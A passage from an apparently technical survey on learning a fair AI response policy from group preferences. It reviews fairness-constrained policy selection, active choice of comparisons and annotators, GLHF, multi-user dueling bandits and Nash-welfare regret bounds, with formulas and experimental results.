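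When each group's value must meet a minimum, the learner can reject a policy either for breaking that constraint or for having a lower average than another policy that meets it. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the minimum is 0 and the best policy gives two equally large groups a value of 1 each. Another policy gives one group 1 and the other slightly less than 0. Showing that this policy breaks the constraint would take many samples, but its average is so much lower that the learner can reject it without checking the constraint. Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to data from the International Stroke Trial, where a constraint protecting elderly patients changed which treatment policy ranked first.

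In *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define fairness as a limit on the gap between groups and look for the policy with the best average performance within that limit. This differs from maximizing egalitarian welfare, since a policy that serves everyone equally badly meets the limit.

Their method estimates how fast the probability of each possible mistake falls as data accumulate. Suppose the gap between two groups' averages differs from the limit by s, the groups' scores have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and they receive shares α₁ and α₂ of the T samples. The probability of misjudging whether the gap is within the limit is then roughly e^(−RT), where

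R = s² / ( 2 · (σ₁²/α₁ + σ₂²/α₂) )

For s = 0.1, standard deviations of 0.5 and shares of 10%, 3,000 samples give a probability of about 5%.

The best fair policy must meet the fairness limit for every pair of groups, so its rate is the lowest over all pairs. One clear violation is enough to rule out an unfair policy, so its rate is at least the highest over the pairs that break the limit. Policies that perform worse on average can also be ruled out for that reason. The algorithm estimates these rates from an initial sample, chooses the sampling shares that make the lowest rate as high as possible, collects a batch, and repeats. A minimum share for every cell protects against misleading early results.

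Liu and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives: equal allocation, a rule based only on average performance, and a rule based on both performance and constraints but not designed for policy-group pairs. They ran each test 500 times.

- In a simulated emergency department with 12 policies and two patient groups, the new method chose the best fair policy about 80% of the time with 5,000 samples. The constraint-aware rule came closest.
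- In a simulated call centre, also with 12 policies and two customer groups, the new method did best or nearly best at every budget. The constraint-aware rule was again close behind, and the rule based only on average performance did poorly.
- In an artificial problem where the best fair policy was close to the fairness limit, the new method and the constraint-aware rule were right more than 70% of the time with 10,000 samples. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.1025 to 0.098, without changing which policy was best, no method reached 70%.

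Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from taking the constraint into account, and a smaller part from the new allocation rule. The third test shows that a strict limit can require a large budget. Near the point where the best fair policy changes, halving the distance to that point quadruples the required budget.

### When each group can choose from a menu

If the assistant offers a menu of response styles and people pick the one they like, the menu's value to a group is the value of that group's favourite style on it. Shahverdikondori, Badri and Kiyavash (2025) study a problem of this form in *Best Group Identification in Multi-Objective Bandits*, where "group" again means a bundle of arms. Each arm has a separate reward for each objective, and a bundle's score on an objective is the reward of its best arm for that objective. In the city's case, the arms are response styles, the bundles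 are menus, and the objectives are the interests of the different groups of people.

Weighted average welfare reverses the asymmetry. The lower bound then requires samples from every style on a rejected menu, because any one of them might have been good enough to make that menu the best. For the accepted menu, the bound applies only to the total number of samples.

Shahverdikondori and colleagues' first algorithm finds all the menus that no other menu beats for every group. The best menu under egalitarian welfare is always among them, so the city could use this algorithm before it chooses a welfare function. But the algorithm can need many more samples than their second one, which uses known weights for the objectives. In a test with five bundles of five arms and three objectives, the first took about 7.2 million samples and the second took between 125,000 and 535,000, depending on the weights.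 Part of the difference may come from the first algorithm's precision setting. They also note that their confidence bounds are wider than necessary in practice. Neither algorithm directly maximizes egalitarian welfare.

### Comparisons instead of scores

The simplest way to use these methods with pairwise comparisons is to compare every policy with the same fallback, such as the city's telephone line. Each cell's value is then the policy's win rate against the fallback, and the elimination algorithm works without changes.

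This can require many more answers. Suppose the values in the city's table are rewards relative to the fallback, on the Bradley-Terry scale, and there is only one prompt. Newcomers then prefer A to the fallback 64.6% of the time and C 62.2% of the time, so a gap of 0.1 in reward becomes a gap of 0.023 in win rate. The five checks add up to about 4,500 units instead of 242, and equal allocation takes about 16,700 instead of 900. Active allocation still reduces the total by a factor of 3.7, but the city's 3,000 comparisons may be too few to distinguish A from C.

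With several prompts, win rates can also rank policies differently from average rewards. A policy whose reward is 1 higher than the fallback's on every prompt wins 73% of comparisons. A policy whose reward is 4 higher on half the prompts and 1 lower on the rest wins only 63%, although its average reward is higher. To maximize the lowest expected reward, the learner has to estimate rewards for each prompt before averaging them.

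Comparing two policies directly avoids the fallback but leaves no common zero for measuring the groups' welfare. If every group prefers A to C, A still has the higher egalitarian welfare. But in the city's example, newcomers and residents prefer A while business owners prefer C, so direct comparisons cannot settle the choice. A group that strongly dislikes a policy may still be better off under it than the other groups, so its dislike is no longer enough to reject the policy.

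## Which responses should be compared, and by whom?

As the earlier noise figures showed, a pair that splits a group evenly gives a more precise estimate of the reward gap than a lopsided pair. If a group prefers the better response with probability p, the estimate from n comparisons has a variance of about

1 / (n · p · (1 − p))

With n comparisons of a pair of responses, the variance of the estimated log-odds of preference is about 4/n when people are evenly split and about 21/n when 95% prefer the same response. The lopsided pair therefore needs about 526 comparisons to match the precision of 100 on the even one.

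When the reward gap between A and B is very large, the learner can estimate it more precisely by finding a response C with a reward about halfway between theirs. It spends half the comparisons on A against C and half on C against B, then adds the two estimated gaps. The errors add up too, so this method has lower variance than comparing A with B directly only for gaps above about 3.3. At a gap of 5, it cuts the variance from 150/n to 57/n.

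If every group prefers A to B, the learner only needs to know the direction of each group's reward gap, not its exact size. When 95% of a group prefer A, the majority of just five answers is right 99.9% of the time. When the reward gap is 0.1 and only 52.5% prefer the better response, it takes about 1,100 answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Nearly even pairs need the fewest answers to measure the gap but the most to find out which response is better, and choosing the worse response loses little welfare. The size of the gap matters when groups disagree, because the learner then has to weigh one group's gain against another's loss.

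The most informative pair may also be irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the city has narrowed its choice to short answers and step-by-step answers, while newcomers split evenly between two layouts for full legal detail. Asking them about the layouts estimates the gap within that pair more precisely than asking about any other pair would estimate its gap, but it cannot change the choice of policy unless the layouts share features with short or step-by-step answers.

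### Comparing the current winner with its strongest rival

Voting theorists have a method for finding decisive questions directly. In *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (2011), Lu and Boutilier try to find an election's winner without asking voters for full rankings. Their main example is the Borda rule. With m alternatives, each voter gives m − 1 points to their favourite, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0, and the alternative with the most points wins.

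The learner keeps every set of rankings that is consistent with the answers so far. For an alternative a and a rival w, it computes

PMR(a, w) = the largest possible value of score(w) − score(a)

over all those rankings. PMR stands for pairwise max regret. The largest PMR over all rivals is the most that choosing a could cost, and the learner provisionally chooses the alternative for which this figure is lowest. Once the figure reaches 0, the choice is certain to be a winner.

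This cautious choice can be an alternative that cannot win. In an example from Lu and Boutilier, an alternative gets one point from each voter who ranks it in their top two. Alternative b is certain to score 20 points, and either a or c must score at least 21. The learner still chooses b, because b can fall at most 11 points short of the winner, while a and c could each fall 21 points short.

To pick its next question, the learner repeats these steps:

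1. Find the current choice a and the rival w that could beat it by the most.
2. For each voter, find the consistent ranking that favours w over a the most.
3. Find the voter and the comparison for which a favourable answer would reduce w's possible advantage the most.
4. Ask that voter, and discard the rankings that contradict the answer.

With ten alternatives, a voter who has answered nothing might rank w first and a last, which would give w a 9-point advantage. If the voter then says they prefer a to w, w is at least 1 point behind, so one answer has cut w's largest possible advantage by 10 points. If the voter prefers w, the advantage could still be 9, and later questions concern alternatives that might rank between the two.

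Lu and Boutilier tested the method on 5,000 people's rankings of sushi and on 3,662 complete ballots from the Dublin North constituency in Ireland's 2002 election. They compared it with asking random questions and with always asking the question guaranteed to reveal the most new pairwise preferences. The table shows the average number of comparisons per voter needed to be certain of the winner. The last column shows the number an efficient sorting method needs for a full ranking.

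| Data | Winner against rival | Most new preferences | Random | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, 10 varieties | 11.82 | 20.64 | 20.63 | 25 |
| Dublin North, 12 candidates | 18.57 | 31.82 | 31.22 | 33 |

Choosing questions to collect as much information as possible was no better than asking at random, but concentrating on the winner and its rival reduced the number of questions by about 40%. The reduction was larger when an approximate answer was enough. On the Dublin ballots, 5.82 comparisons per voter cut the possible regret to 18% of its initial value, while random questioning needed about 24. The remaining regret is still about two rank positions per voter in the worst case. The advantage was smaller when voters named their next favourite instead of comparing pairs, and the method needed nearly complete rankings in simulations where voters' rankings were almost random.

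*Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) adapts the method to an egalitarian rule, which picks the alternative whose lowest rank among all voters is highest. Under this rule, a single answer may not reduce the possible regret. If three voters might each rank the current choice last, the learner must question all three before the worst case improves. The experiments cover only Borda and similar scoring rules, so they do not show how many questions the egalitarian version saves.

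The method treats every answer as final, so with preference data, a single careless answer would permanently rule out a voter's true ranking. For the city, the natural substitute is a confidence set for each group's rewards, with welfare in place of the Borda score. The learner would look for the rival policy that could beat the current one by the most, then query the group and pair whose answer could shrink that gap. The proof that the method ends with a winner does not cover this version. The Borda rule also avoids the problem of the missing zero and unit by giving every voter the same scale, but it treats each step in a ranking as equally large.

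### Choosing the conversation and the annotator together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the learner choose both the question and the person who answers it. A question is a conversation, meaning a prompt with two possible responses. The annotators, called teachers, all share one reward function θ · φ(x, a), but they differ in how reliably they follow it. If z is the difference between the two responses' features, a teacher prefers the first response with probability

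p = σ(β · θ · z)

where β is the teacher's reliability on that topic. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random.

The learner chooses questions by D-optimal design, a standard method from the statistics of experiments. It adds up the information from all the answers in a matrix H and tries to make the determinant of H as large as possible, which makes the confidence region around θ as small as possible in volume. A new answer multiplies the determinant by

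1 + β² · p(1 − p) · zᵀH⁻¹z

The learner computes this value for every available combination of conversation and teacher, using its current estimate of θ, and chooses the combination with the highest value for its next query. The last factor, zᵀH⁻¹z, is large when the estimate of the reward gap between the two responses is still uncertain.

Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable teacher is not always the most informative, because p also depends on β. For a reward gap of 1, β² · p(1 − p) is 0.20 at β = 1, peaks at 0.44 at β = 2.4 and falls to 0.17 at β = 5. A near-perfect teacher almost always picks the better response, so the choices show which response is better but little about how much better. They take this result as a reason to include teachers from different disciplines. In their model, however, these teachers differ only in how noisy their choices are and share the same point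 of view.

They also prove that the estimate of θ approaches the best precision that any D-optimal design could achieve. A cautious policy based on the estimate, chosen for its worst case over the confidence region, has a regret of order

√(d · log T / T)

for T answers and d features, multiplied by a term for how well the data cover the best policy. Random questions that cover all the features also give a rate of about 1/√T, so active selection improves the constant and not the rate. The proofs assume that the learner knows every teacher's reliability in advance.

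In a simulation with 5 features, 20 teachers and 1,000 answers, choosing both the conversation and the teacher gave an average estimation error of 1.25. The error was 1.48 when the learner chose only the conversation, 2.16 when it chose only the teacher and 3.30 when it chose neither. All four errors are large, since the true weight vector has length 1.12. Asking in batches of 100 raised the error of the full method to only 1.35 and cut the computing time from about 1,000 seconds to 18. Batching is also useful for a human panel, whose members could answer many questions at once.

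Liu and colleagues also used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each answer. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, estimated each group's reliability on each topic, and let the learner buy 5,000 answers. They then used the resulting reward model to choose among two to four responses to each question. With batches of 50, the chosen responses had the following average human scores:

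| What the learner chose actively | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conversation and teacher | 69.74 |
| Teacher only | 69.33 |
| Neither | 68.71 |
| Conversation only | 68.45 |

The gain over random selection was about one point, or half a point with batches of 100. Choosing only the conversation was slightly worse than choosing at random, even though it greatly improved the estimates in the simulation. On other benchmarks, the full method's reward model picked the better response in 81% to 91% of general chat examples, compared with 68% to 85% for random selection. On coding tasks, it was right only 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 53% to 58% for random selection.

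The shared reward function makes the method risky for groups with different tastes. Suppose most annotators like short answers and newcomers dislike them. The model cannot represent this disagreement, so it can only fit the newcomers' choices by giving newcomers a reliability β near 0. Because the selection score contains β², the learner would then rarely query newcomers again. It would estimate the majority's reward precisely but collect the least data from the group that the policy serves worst.

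Giving each group its own weights avoids this, but D-optimal design then gives little guidance on which groups to ask. The determinant for all the groups together is the product of their separate determinants, each of which grows as n_g^d, where n_g is the number of answers from group g and d is the number of features. If d is the same for every group, the product is largest when every group answers equally often, whatever its noise level or importance for welfare. The method would still choose which pairs to compare, but it would divide the budget among groups as uniform collection does.

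D-optimal design also allocates comparisons to features that don't affect the decision. If there are ten features and each available pair differs in only one of them, it assigns a tenth of the comparisons to each feature. If the two leading policies differ in only one feature, nine tenths of the comparisons don't help choose between them, and the standard error of the estimated gap between them is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if every comparison tested that feature.

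A more suitable target is the variance of the estimated welfare difference between the two leading policies, A and B. With separate weights for each group, this is approximately

Σ_g c_gᵀ H_g⁻¹ c_g, where c_g = w_g(A) · φ_A − w_g(B) · φ_B

Here φ_A and φ_B are the policies' average features, w_g(A) and w_g(B) are the welfare sensitivities, and H_g is the information from group g's answers. At each step, the learner would choose the combination of group and pair of responses that reduces the sum the most. This rule favours groups with high sensitivity and pairs that resemble the choice between A and B. It follows from textbook experimental design and the earlier first-order calculation, but the theorems of Liu and colleagues don't cover it.

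### Comparing the current policy with a random alternative

GLHF, or Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, is the algorithm that Brodkey and colleagues use to obtain their welfare guarantee for every group. It needs no estimate of rewards. Each person belongs to one or more groups and answers a single question about m responses to a fixed prompt. The learner keeps a separate random policy for each group and proceeds as follows:

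1. When a person arrives, combine the policies of all the groups that the person belongs to into a current policy.
2. Draw one response from the current policy and another at random from the remaining responses, and ask which is better.
3. In each of the person's groups, shift probability towards the winner and away from the loser. Also adjust how much each group's policy counts in future combinations.
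4. After T people have answered, average the current policies from all the rounds.

The pairing rule reduces the number of comparisons needed because the learner only has to test whether some alternative beats its current policy. If the policy almost always gives response A, only the m − 1 pairs that include A matter, out of m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs. With ten responses, that is 9 pairs instead of 45. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed for a given error is proportional to m − 1 with this rule and to m(m − 1)/2 with random pairs. When the current policy gives every response equally often, the rule is the same as drawing pairs at random, so the benefit appears only as the policy concentrates on fewer responses.

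The error for group k is the margin by which its members would prefer the best fixed policy to the learned one, meaning the chance that the fixed policy wins a comparison minus the chance that it loses. With high probability, the error is at most

8√q + 8q, where q = R · H / (T · p_k)

R is m − 1 or m(m − 1)/2, p_k is the group's share of the people who answer, and H grows slowly with the number of groups and the number of answers. A group that makes up 10% of users therefore needs ten times as many answers in total as a group that includes everyone. The learner cannot correct this imbalance because it chooses which pair to show but not who answers.

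The bound has large constants. In the setting Brodkey and colleagues use for their experiments, with 3,000 answers, four responses, six groups and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 0.85 for the whole population. For a group with a 10% share, it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, because no margin can exceed 1.

The experiments give better results than the bound. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person, with the higher-rated coffee always winning. Their six overlapping groups included one for everybody and others defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They measured distortion, the welfare that a group would get from its own best fixed policy divided by the welfare it gets from the learned policy. A value of 1 means no loss. The figures for the worst-off group by this measure were:

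| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| A coffee at random | 1.12 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for one policy that no other policy beats in the population as a whole. Under it, the worst-off group lost about 22% of the welfare available from a fixed policy, compared with 7% under GLHF. The same algorithm without groups scored 1.25, so most of this improvement comes from serving different groups differently, which the city cannot do. Serving a random coffee was better for the worst-off group than either method that learned a single policy from everyone's answers.

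Choosing pairs actively has a much smaller effect. The next table compares the two ways of pairing for GLHF with groups. In the second dataset, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue.

| Ratings | Noise in the answers | Random pairs | Active pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | None | 1.0913 | 1.0795 |
| Coffee | β = 4 | 1.105 | 1.093 |
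| Sky | None | 1.0986 | 1.0695 |
| Sky | β = 4 | 1.103 | 1.059 |

In the noiseless sky test, active pairing needed 674 comparisons to match random pairing with about 1,350. In the coffee test, it did not consistently beat random pairing early on. The gains were probably modest partly because Brodkey and colleagues required every policy to stay fairly close to a random choice among the responses. This leaves the current policy too spread out for the pairing rule to help much. With only four or six responses, there are also few irrelevant pairs to avoid.

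### A loss that no choice of pairs can remove

Choosing better comparisons can reduce the error from having too few answers, but it cannot always reveal how strongly people feel. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when each person answers only one comparison, no adaptive choice of pairs can improve the worst-case factor given earlier, however many people answer. That factor is 1.08 at β = 1, which guarantees about 92% of the best possible welfare, and 2.53 at β = 5, which guarantees about 39%.

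The proof uses a population in which every comparison splits evenly. Suppose β = 5 and 20% of people are enthusiasts, who value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Enthusiasts choose A over another response 99% of the time, and the rest choose it 38% of the time, so overall A is chosen in half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly, because each person values those responses equally.

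A's average value is 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08, so A is about 2.5 times as good. But the answers would look the same if a different response were the enthusiasts' favourite, so the learner can only guess. With many responses, it will almost always guess wrong.

A paid panel can avoid this limit by asking each person several questions. After ten comparisons between A and other responses, an enthusiast would have chosen A about ten times and anyone else about four times. The learner could then tell the two types apart and estimate how much each has at stake, if everyone has the same β. If β varies, someone who chose A every time might have only a mild preference and answer carefully.

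Questions about gambles would not solve the problem in this example. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2007) ask a user whether an option is better than a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The answers show how strong a preference is, but on a scale that runs from that person's worst outcome to their best, so the enthusiasts' 1 and everyone else's 0.1 would both become 1.

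The limit is also less severe for groups whose members agree. Suppose β = 5 and the group's best shared policy gives its members, on average, 0.05 less than their individual favourites would. With unlimited answers, GLHF then loses at most 0.08 compared with that shared policy. This kind of loss does not arise in the city's model, where all members of a group have the same rewards, but it would if "newcomers" included several types of people with different tastes and different amounts at stake. Even then, the loss may be well below the worst case. At β = 4 the worst case is a factor of 2.07, whereas GLHF's worst-group distortion in the two experiments was at most 1.105.

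### Asking people whose answers help to predict others

Within a group, the learner must still decide which members to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Whom to Query for What*, study surveys in which only some people can answer in each round, and use their answers to predict everyone else's. Their method combines two models. A language model, trained on earlier survey responses, predicts how each person would answer. A graph neural network, which passes information along links between related items, connects people to their demographic characteristics and to the answers they have given. Each round has four steps:

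1. For every candidate question, the language model estimates how much the answers would reduce uncertainty about a separate set of target questions, added up over all the people. The learner picks the question with the largest expected reduction.
2. The graph network places people with similar characteristics and answers close together. The learner divides them into clusters and asks the person at the centre of each one.
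3. The network uses the new answers to fill in answers for the people who were not asked.
4. The learner adds both the real and the predicted answers to the record and starts the next round.

Ding and colleagues prove that picking the best question and respondents one round at a time yields at least a constant fraction of the information that the best overall plan would give. Their main assumption is that an answer adds less information when the learner already has more answers. Simulating several rounds ahead made little difference in practice.

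The method was trained on people from the American South and tested on people from the West, using three opinion datasets. On the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, with 10% of people answering in each round, its accuracy on the target questions was 17.1% higher in relative terms than that of the strongest alternative after one round, and 12.6% higher after four. Using a language model alone to fill in missing answers did not consistently help, so the links between people seem to matter.

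Predicted answers were much less accurate for some people than for others. In one test, asking 50% of people in each round instead of 10% raised average accuracy after four rounds only from 48.8% to 50.7%, but raised it from 35.6% to 54.5% for the tenth of people whose predictions benefited most from real answers. Some of this contrast follows from how Ding and colleagues defined that tenth, but it shows that a good average can hide large errors for people unlike their neighbours in the network.

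The method aims for accurate predictions across the whole population, not high welfare, so it would not send newcomers extra questions even if a policy served them badly. Once the city has decided how many newcomers to ask, it could still use the method to choose a varied set of them. The city should not count the predicted answers as new data when it computes confidence bounds. If 30 newcomers answer and the model predicts answers for another 270, bounds based on all 300 would be about a third as wide as they should be.

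## What changes when users bear the cost of exploration?

If the city learns from live users instead of a paid panel, people receive the responses they compare, so every test of a bad response lowers their welfare. The city then wants low cumulative regret, not just a good policy after a separate learning phase.

The simplest strategy is to explore for N rounds and then commit to the policy that looks best. If each exploratory round reduces welfare by one unit and the remaining error reduces it by about 1/√N in each later round, total regret over T rounds is about N + T/√N. The best N and the resulting regret are both of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the best N is about 6,300 and the regret is about 18,900.

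Optimistic methods can often reduce regret to order √T. They show only options that might still be the best, so most experiments serve users fairly well. This approach doesn't work if the learner can get the information it needs only by showing options already known to be bad.

### Scoring options against each user's favourite

That problem arises in the multi-user dueling bandit of Ahmed and Ghasemi, where all D users compare the same two of K options in every round. Each user could represent one of the city's groups. They assume that every user has a favourite that beats every other option more than half the time. The learner maximizes the product of the users' expected scores, which measure how often an option beats each user's favourite.

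Their first algorithm, Fair-Explore-Then-Commit, has three phases:

1. Find every user's favourite with a knockout tournament. Each comparison counts for all users at once, and the learner drops an option for a user once it is confident that the option is not that user's favourite.
2. Compare each favourite with every other option L times, and use the win rates to estimate the scores.
3. Compute the random policy with the highest estimated product of scores, and draw both options from it in all remaining rounds.

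The second phase can take a long time. With ten options, a million rounds and ten users who each have a different favourite, the formula for L gives about 5,700 comparisons per pair if its unspecified constant is 1. The 90 pairs would then use more than half the rounds. Ahmed and Ghasemi set the constant to 0.25 in their experiments.

The second algorithm, Fair-ε-Greedy, starts with the same tournament but keeps exploring afterwards. In each round, it tests a favourite against another option with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise follows the policy that currently looks best. It can recover from poor early estimates, but it has to recompute the policy throughout.

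Both algorithms have regret of at most order

D^(2/3) · K^(1/3) · F^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + K·D/Δ²

ignoring logarithmic factors. F is the number of different favourites, and Δ is the smallest distance from an even split in any user's preference between two options. The second term is the cost of finding the favourites. With ten users and ten options, it is 10,000 if Δ is 0.1 but a million if Δ is 0.01.

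### Why the regret cannot fall faster

Ahmed and Ghasemi also prove that, for any algorithm, some problem leads to a regret of at least order

T^(2/3) · min(K, D)^(1/3)

The city example shows the hard problem most clearly. Suppose newcomers share a first language that nobody else can read, and their favorite reply is in that language. Two English replies, A and B, both score almost 1 with residents and business owners. Newcomers choose the reply in their own language over A just over 50% of the time and over B 55% of the time, so A scores almost 1 with them and B scores 0.9. A is therefore the better choice for everyone.

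To measure these scores, the city has to show A and B next to the reply that most people can't read. Picking the better of A and B with 95% confidence takes about 540 comparisons for each, or 1,080 rounds in total. One of the two replies shown in each round has zero Nash welfare, so the city loses about half a unit per round, or about 540 units overall. If it skips these tests and picks B, it loses 0.1 units in every round.

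More generally, let ε be the size of a gap like the one between 50% and 55%. Detecting it takes about 1/ε² comparisons per candidate, each of which adds regret, while missing it adds regret of about εT. With m candidates, these two amounts are equal when ε is about (m/T)^(1/3), which makes the regret of order m^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The proof uses min(K, D)/2 candidates, each of which is some user's favourite and acceptable to everyone.

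The proof allows any pattern of pairwise preferences, so newcomers' choices between A and B may not reveal how either compares with their favourite. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out. Newcomers' direct choices between A and B would show which one they prefer, so the city would not need the unreadable reply to tell A and B apart. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the T^(2/3) rate for Bradley-Terry preferences.

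A different hard problem might still exist under Bradley-Terry, because comparing A with B reveals only the gap between their rewards. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and A ties with the favourite, A scores 1 and B scores 0.54, a ratio of 1.9. If the gap between A and B is the same but A is 3 below the favourite, the scores are 0.095 and 0.036, a ratio of 2.6. Nash welfare depends on this ratio when other groups prefer B, and the city can learn the ratio only from comparisons that involve the favourite.

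The way Ahmed and Ghasemi score options seems to matter more to their result than fairness does, though they present the result as a consequence of fairness. In the hard problem, a utilitarian learner also loses most of the available welfare when it shows the unreadable reply, and they conjecture that the bound extends to other welfare functions. Regret can also grow at the same rate with a single set of preferences. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound of order d^(2/3)·T^(2/3), where d is the number of features, for a learner that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) contains an earlier proof with much the same structure. These average scores depend partly on comparisons with poor options. When the aim is only to find one user's favourite, regret can grow as slowly as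 log T.

### Asking one group at a time

Ahmed and Ghasemi leave the case where only some users answer in each round to future work, but it should follow from their theorem that the lower bound still holds if the city can ask only one group per round. If a method that asked one group at a time had lower regret than the bound allows, a learner that received everyone's answers could run the same method and ignore the other answers, which would contradict the theorem.

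The upper bounds don't carry over in this way, because both algorithms use each comparison to learn about all users at once. If different groups needed answers about the same pair, the city would have to show that pair repeatedly.

The inference also depends on everybody still receiving the responses on trial. In the example, only the newcomers' answers distinguish A from B, and newcomers like the reply that others can't read. If the city showed the test pairs only to newcomers and gave everyone else an English reply, the tests would cause almost no welfare loss. Even a city that learns mainly from live users could therefore gain a lot by using a small panel for comparisons that would harm other groups.

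### Ratings instead of comparisons

If users gave numerical ratings, the city could learn how much newcomers like reply A by showing it to them. Jones, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) study this version in *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*. Every user receives the same option, and the learner again maximizes the product of the users' values. Their optimistic algorithm has regret of order √(DKT) + DK, ignoring logarithmic factors.

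The advantage depends on using the product rather than the geometric mean. In *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) study ratings with the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare as defined for the city. They prove that the best possible regret for N users over T rounds grows as T^((N−1)/N), apart from logarithmic factors. The rate is slower because the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to values near zero. The table compares the rates at one million rounds, ignoring all other factors.

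| Answers | Welfare | Rate | Regret at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Product | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Comparisons | Product | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Ratings, 3 users | Geometric mean | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Ratings, 10 users | Geometric mean | T^(9/10) | 251,000 |

For the product, switching from ratings to comparisons raises the average loss per round from 0.001 to 0.01. Including the numbers of users and options narrows the difference. With ten of each, the upper bound for ratings is about 10,000 and the lower bound for comparisons is about 21,500. The upper bound for Ahmed and Ghasemi's algorithms is about 215,000, ten times the lower bound for comparisons, so a better algorithm may be possible. Constants could also change the order in the table. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound includes a factor of 1/N³, which is 1/1,000 for ten users.

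The problem is harder when tastes change. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make the average loss shrink towards zero if ratings can change arbitrarily from round to round and the learner sees ratings only for the option it showed. Regret of order √T is possible again when users rate all the options after every round.

Communication limits can also slow learning. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, study learners that exchange ratings over an unreliable network. Their upper bound on regret is of order T^(3/4) when the goal is to maximize the product of values, and √T when the goal is to find options that no other option beats on every criterion. They attribute the slower rate to fairness, but because both results are upper bounds, the difference may partly reflect the algorithm or the proof.

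### Simulated users and sushi rankings

Ahmed and Ghasemi tested their algorithms on ten simulated users and ten options. They compared the algorithms with versions that maximize the sum of scores, and with a rule that shows a randomly chosen user's favourite in each round. For each measure, the utilitarian row gives the better result from two sum-maximizing versions.

| Method | Regret (product) | Worst-off user's total score | Geometric mean of totals | Average total |
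|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-Explore-Then-Commit | 202 | 70,500 | 107,400 | 110,200 |
| Fair-ε-Greedy | 216 | 71,800 | 107,000 | 109,600 |
| Utilitarian | 405 | 47,100 | 103,800 | 113,500 |
| Random user's favourite | 577 | 73,600 | 98,700 | 100,100 |

Fair-Explore-Then-Commit has half the regret of the utilitarian version and gives the worst-off user a 50% higher total, but its average is 3% lower. Its geometric mean is only about 3% higher. The product of the scores magnifies such differences, since a 3% change in each of ten scores changes their product by about a third.

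They also divided the 5,000 people in the sushi dataset into five or ten clusters by taste and treated each cluster as one user. The fair algorithms had the lowest regret in both cases. With ten clusters, showing a random cluster's favourite was slightly better for the worst-off cluster but had much higher regret. Before the test, they moved every preference between 40% and 60% to whichever limit was nearer, which removed the close pairs that make favourites hard to find.

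### Moving towards every group's target

Groups may agree on how simple or precise a response is but disagree about how much each quality matters. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses this structure for RLHF with several groups. All groups share one reward function for each quality. Each group has its own weights for the qualities, its own exponent for combining the rewards, as in the isoelastic formula, and a minimum for the combined value. The combinations of rewards that reach this minimum form the group's target set.

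The first of two welfare rules, the consensus rule, minimizes the distance between the policy's average rewards and the region where all the target sets overlap. The second, the malfare rule, combines the squared distances to each group's target set in a power mean with exponent q, so a higher q gives more influence to the group furthest from its target.

In the online version, the learner chooses which policy to try in each round:

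1. It estimates the rewards, and estimates each group's weights from how often the group mentions each quality.
2. It finds the direction from the average reward vector so far to the target.
3. It uses this direction as a set of weights and picks an optimistic policy for the weighted sum of rewards.
4. It draws two responses from this policy. Each group names the quality on which they differ most and says which response is better on that quality.

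Suppose the policies so far average 0.4 for simplicity and 0.5 for precision. Newcomers want at least 0.5 on both, while business owners want 0.2 × simplicity + 0.8 × precision to be at least 0.6. The nearest point that satisfies both groups is 0.5 for simplicity and 0.625 for precision. The next policy therefore maximizes a reward with 44% weight on simplicity and 56% on precision. Repeating this step reduces the welfare problem to a series of weighted sums.

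After T rounds, the learner returns the average of all the policies it has tried. Xiong and Singh prove that this average policy's distance from the target exceeds the lowest possible distance by at most order 1/√T under the consensus rule and T^(−1/(2q)) under the malfare rule. At one million rounds, these rates equal 0.001 and, for q = 2, 0.032, but they omit factors that grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. The guarantee also requires a fixed zero point for rewards, which they get by assuming that the average reward of a baseline policy is known.

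This is a weaker guarantee for live users than low cumulative regret. If the learner alternates between very simple and very precise policies, their average may meet both groups' targets even though no single round does.

The experiments used an offline version of the method with existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, so they don't measure how much users lose from exploration. With two artificial groups, the method came closer to the joint target than a variant of the max-min method in seven of ten settings.

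### Several imperfect judges of one objective

Disagreement can also mean that some judges are wrong. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a single ideal objective and M sources of answers, such as annotators or reward models. In each of K rounds, the learner chooses a policy to try, and every source compares its result with that of a fixed reference policy. A source's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones, but the differences total at most ω over all rounds. Regret is the shortfall in the chosen policy's probability of beating the reference under the ideal objective.

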